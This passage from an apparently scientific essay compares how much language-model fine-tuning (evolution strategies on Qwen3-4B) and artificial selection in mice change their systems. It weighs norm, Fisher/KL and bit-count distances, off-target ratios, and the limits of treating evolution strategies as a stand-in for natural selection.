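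Rescaling a network can change relative distance even more. If the one-unit network $f(x)=b\cdot\max(0,ax)$ learns to return $2x$ instead of $x$, its relative distance is 41% when it starts from $(1,1)$ and 1% when it starts from $(10,\,0.1)$. Dividing by the starting norm assumes that the norm is a meaningful scale for the change, but here it depends on how the network splits the same function between two weights. For DNA, the starting norm depends on the code someone chose for the bases.

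A *sensitivity-weighted distance* gives more weight to parameters that affect behaviour more. For networks, this is the Fisher distance. For a population, let $\Delta$ be the changes in variant frequencies, $J$ their effects on the average traits, and $S$ the covariance matrix of the traits. For small changes, the two formulas are

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top J^\top S^{-1}J\,\Delta$$

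If the traits are normally distributed and $S$ stays the same, both give a KL divergence in nats, so weights and DNA have a common unit. This is the most promising repair, but the nats describe different kinds of variation, because they measure change against the randomness in a language model's answers and against the differences among individuals in a population.

The result depends on the amount of variation in both cases. Language models have a *temperature* setting, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities of their possible answers. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.60, the KL divergence is 0.020 nats. Halving the temperature raises the new probability to 0.69 and the divergence to 0.080 nats, without changing the weights. If the mice in a population were half as variable, the same average increase in bone length would give four times as many nats. To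 compare the two in nats, one therefore needs a reason to equate a particular temperature with a particular amount of variation among mice.

Both formulas still need a panel of prompts or traits. In organisms, the effects in $J$ may also depend on the rest of the genome, as they do in the digital organisms of Fortuna and colleagues. Adding up the effects of single changes from one starting point could therefore be badly misleading. Anyone who knew the effects well enough to avoid this problem could compare the phenotypes directly.

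A third proposal is to count the bits needed to describe the change. Suppose the human and chimpanzee genomes differ at 1.3% of three billion sites, ignoring insertions and deletions. Listing those sites takes about 300 million bits, and specifying the new bases takes another 60 million, for a total of 360 million.

Weights are continuous, so the number of bits needed to record their changes depends on the precision used. After training on Countdown, the typical ES change in Qwen3-4B was 0.0014 per weight. Recording all four billion changes would take about 23 billion bits to the nearest 0.0001 and 37 billion to the nearest 0.00001.

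The ES change also has a much shorter description, because ES gets its noise from a random-number generator. A run of 100 steps with 30 copies per step uses 3,000 lists of noise, each generated from a number called a seed. Someone with the original model and the training program could rebuild the change from the 3,000 seeds and 3,000 rewards. At 64 bits per seed and 32 per reward, that is 288,000 bits. Depending on the description, the ES change takes about 65 times as many bits as the difference between the apes, or less than a thousandth as many.

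To count bits, people must agree on the precision and on what the reader of the description already has. Shuvaev and colleagues use the number of parameters as a stand-in for information. This is practical for comparing networks of one design, but it assumes that every parameter is equally informative. Even an agreed count would not measure side effects, because specifying any single-base change in the human genome takes about 33 bits, whether the change is harmless or causes sickle-cell disease.

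### What a functional comparison would need

Comparing behaviour avoids having to match weights with DNA, and using an off-target ratio removes the units. But two ratios can agree by accident. The ratio for the femur in the Longshanks mice was 0.52, and the average ratio under ES in the Qwen3-4B experiments was 0.53. The mouse ratio compares changes in length, while the model ratio compares KL divergences, which grow roughly with the square of the output change. The corresponding ratio of output changes could therefore be 0.73.

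Both ratios must use the same kind of distance. One possibility is to divide each change by its standard deviation across *null runs*, which are untargeted runs such as control lines of mice or models trained with random rewards. In either system, a score of 5 would then mean a change five times the usual variation between null runs. Estimating that variation well takes far more replication than most experiments have. With three null runs and normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

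The comparison should also be made at equal gain on the target, but it is hard to say what increase in shinbone length equals a rise in Countdown accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%. One could measure both gains in null-run standard deviations, but these depend on the size of the experiment. If a breeding population is four times as large, chance changes in a trait's average are half as large, so the same lengthening of the bone would count as twice the gain. Reporting the ratio at several levels of gain is safer than relying on one match.

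The breadth of the test panels is the hardest part to match. With only the femur and humerus in the panel, the average off-target ratio in the Longshanks mice is 0.70. Adding ten traits that did not change would lower it to 0.12. A model's ratio would fall in the same way if researchers added tests whose results fine-tuning had not changed. A biologist who studies only bones and an engineer who tests a model on many subjects, such as chemistry and poetry, could therefore find a large difference between mice and models that came entirely from their panels.

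There is no agreed way to match panels of traits and tasks across species and models, so we can't use a difference between their ratios to tell which process is more targeted. Researchers could draw traits and tasks at random from large catalogues, instead of choosing the ones most likely to change, and require the same number of statistically independent measurements in each panel. Even then, the panels might not be equally close to the target. The femur grows in much the same way as the tibia, but nobody can say which task is as similar to Countdown.

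Some narrower questions avoid this problem. One could test whether stronger selection raises the off-target ratio in mice, and separately whether larger training steps raise it in a model, using a fixed panel for each. One could then compare the direction of the two effects without converting MMLU points into millimetres of femur.

### Why evolution strategies are only a partial stand-in

ES might seem to offer a way around all this. It shares a weight space with GRPO, and it resembles natural selection because it tries random variations and favours the successful ones. The resemblance is more than verbal. The standardised rewards average zero, so an ES update is

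$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\epsilon_i=\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\epsilon)$$

which has the same form as the selection differential, $s=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$. Both processes also accumulate neutral change. Hoy and colleagues mention research that found dynamics like those of a random walk in the evolution of an influenza virus.

Because ES standardises the rewards, its next step is about as long when the copies earn nearly equal rewards as when their rewards differ widely. It rescales rewards between 0.750 and 0.752 to the same standard deviation as rewards between 0.2 and 0.8. In a natural population, by contrast, selection weakens as the differences in fitness shrink.

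ES also can't keep two solutions to the same problem, because it blends its copies into one model after every update. A natural population has no central genome, so its variants can persist for many generations, and separate groups can keep different solutions.

ES also lacks recombination, which could separate helpful variants from harmful neighbours. All the noise in a copy receives the same reward, so the update includes useless changes throughout the model along with the useful ones. Averaging over more copies reduces the useless part but does not separate the changes within a copy.

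Population size therefore has a different effect on neutral change. Quadrupling the number of ES copies divides the expected squared distance by four. In a population of $N$ animals with two copies of each chromosome, let $\mu$ be the neutral mutation rate per copy and generation. About $2N\mu$ new neutral mutations arise in each generation, and each has a chance of $1/(2N)$ of eventually spreading to the whole population. They become fixed at a rate of

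$$2N\mu\times\frac{1}{2N}=\mu$$

which does not depend on $N$. An ES run can't be used to predict how far two genomes should drift apart, even if the step size somehow matched the mutation rate.

ES as used on language models adds noise directly to the weights, so it also has no development, which could affect which side effects appear. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run forward, and ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. When a genomic network generated the cheetah's controller with 4.9 times fewer parameters, the cheetah learned only conventional ways of running. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that networks built from compressed instructions performed as well as directly trained ones, and that their weights varied along far fewer dimensions. These are small artificial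 systems, but the results suggest that how a genome produces a brain can change the solution as well as the weight distance.

Applying ES to the rules for building a network adds a kind of development. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes how Stöckl, Lang and Maass used evolutionary strategies to adjust the probabilities of connections between types of neuron. The resulting networks had some innate abilities, including motor control. Such a system would let researchers measure changes in the inherited rules, the connections and the behaviour of the same network. It would still not be a scale model of an animal because, as Fortuna and colleagues caution, people design the genotype–phenotype maps of artificial systems, whereas natural maps have themselves evolved.
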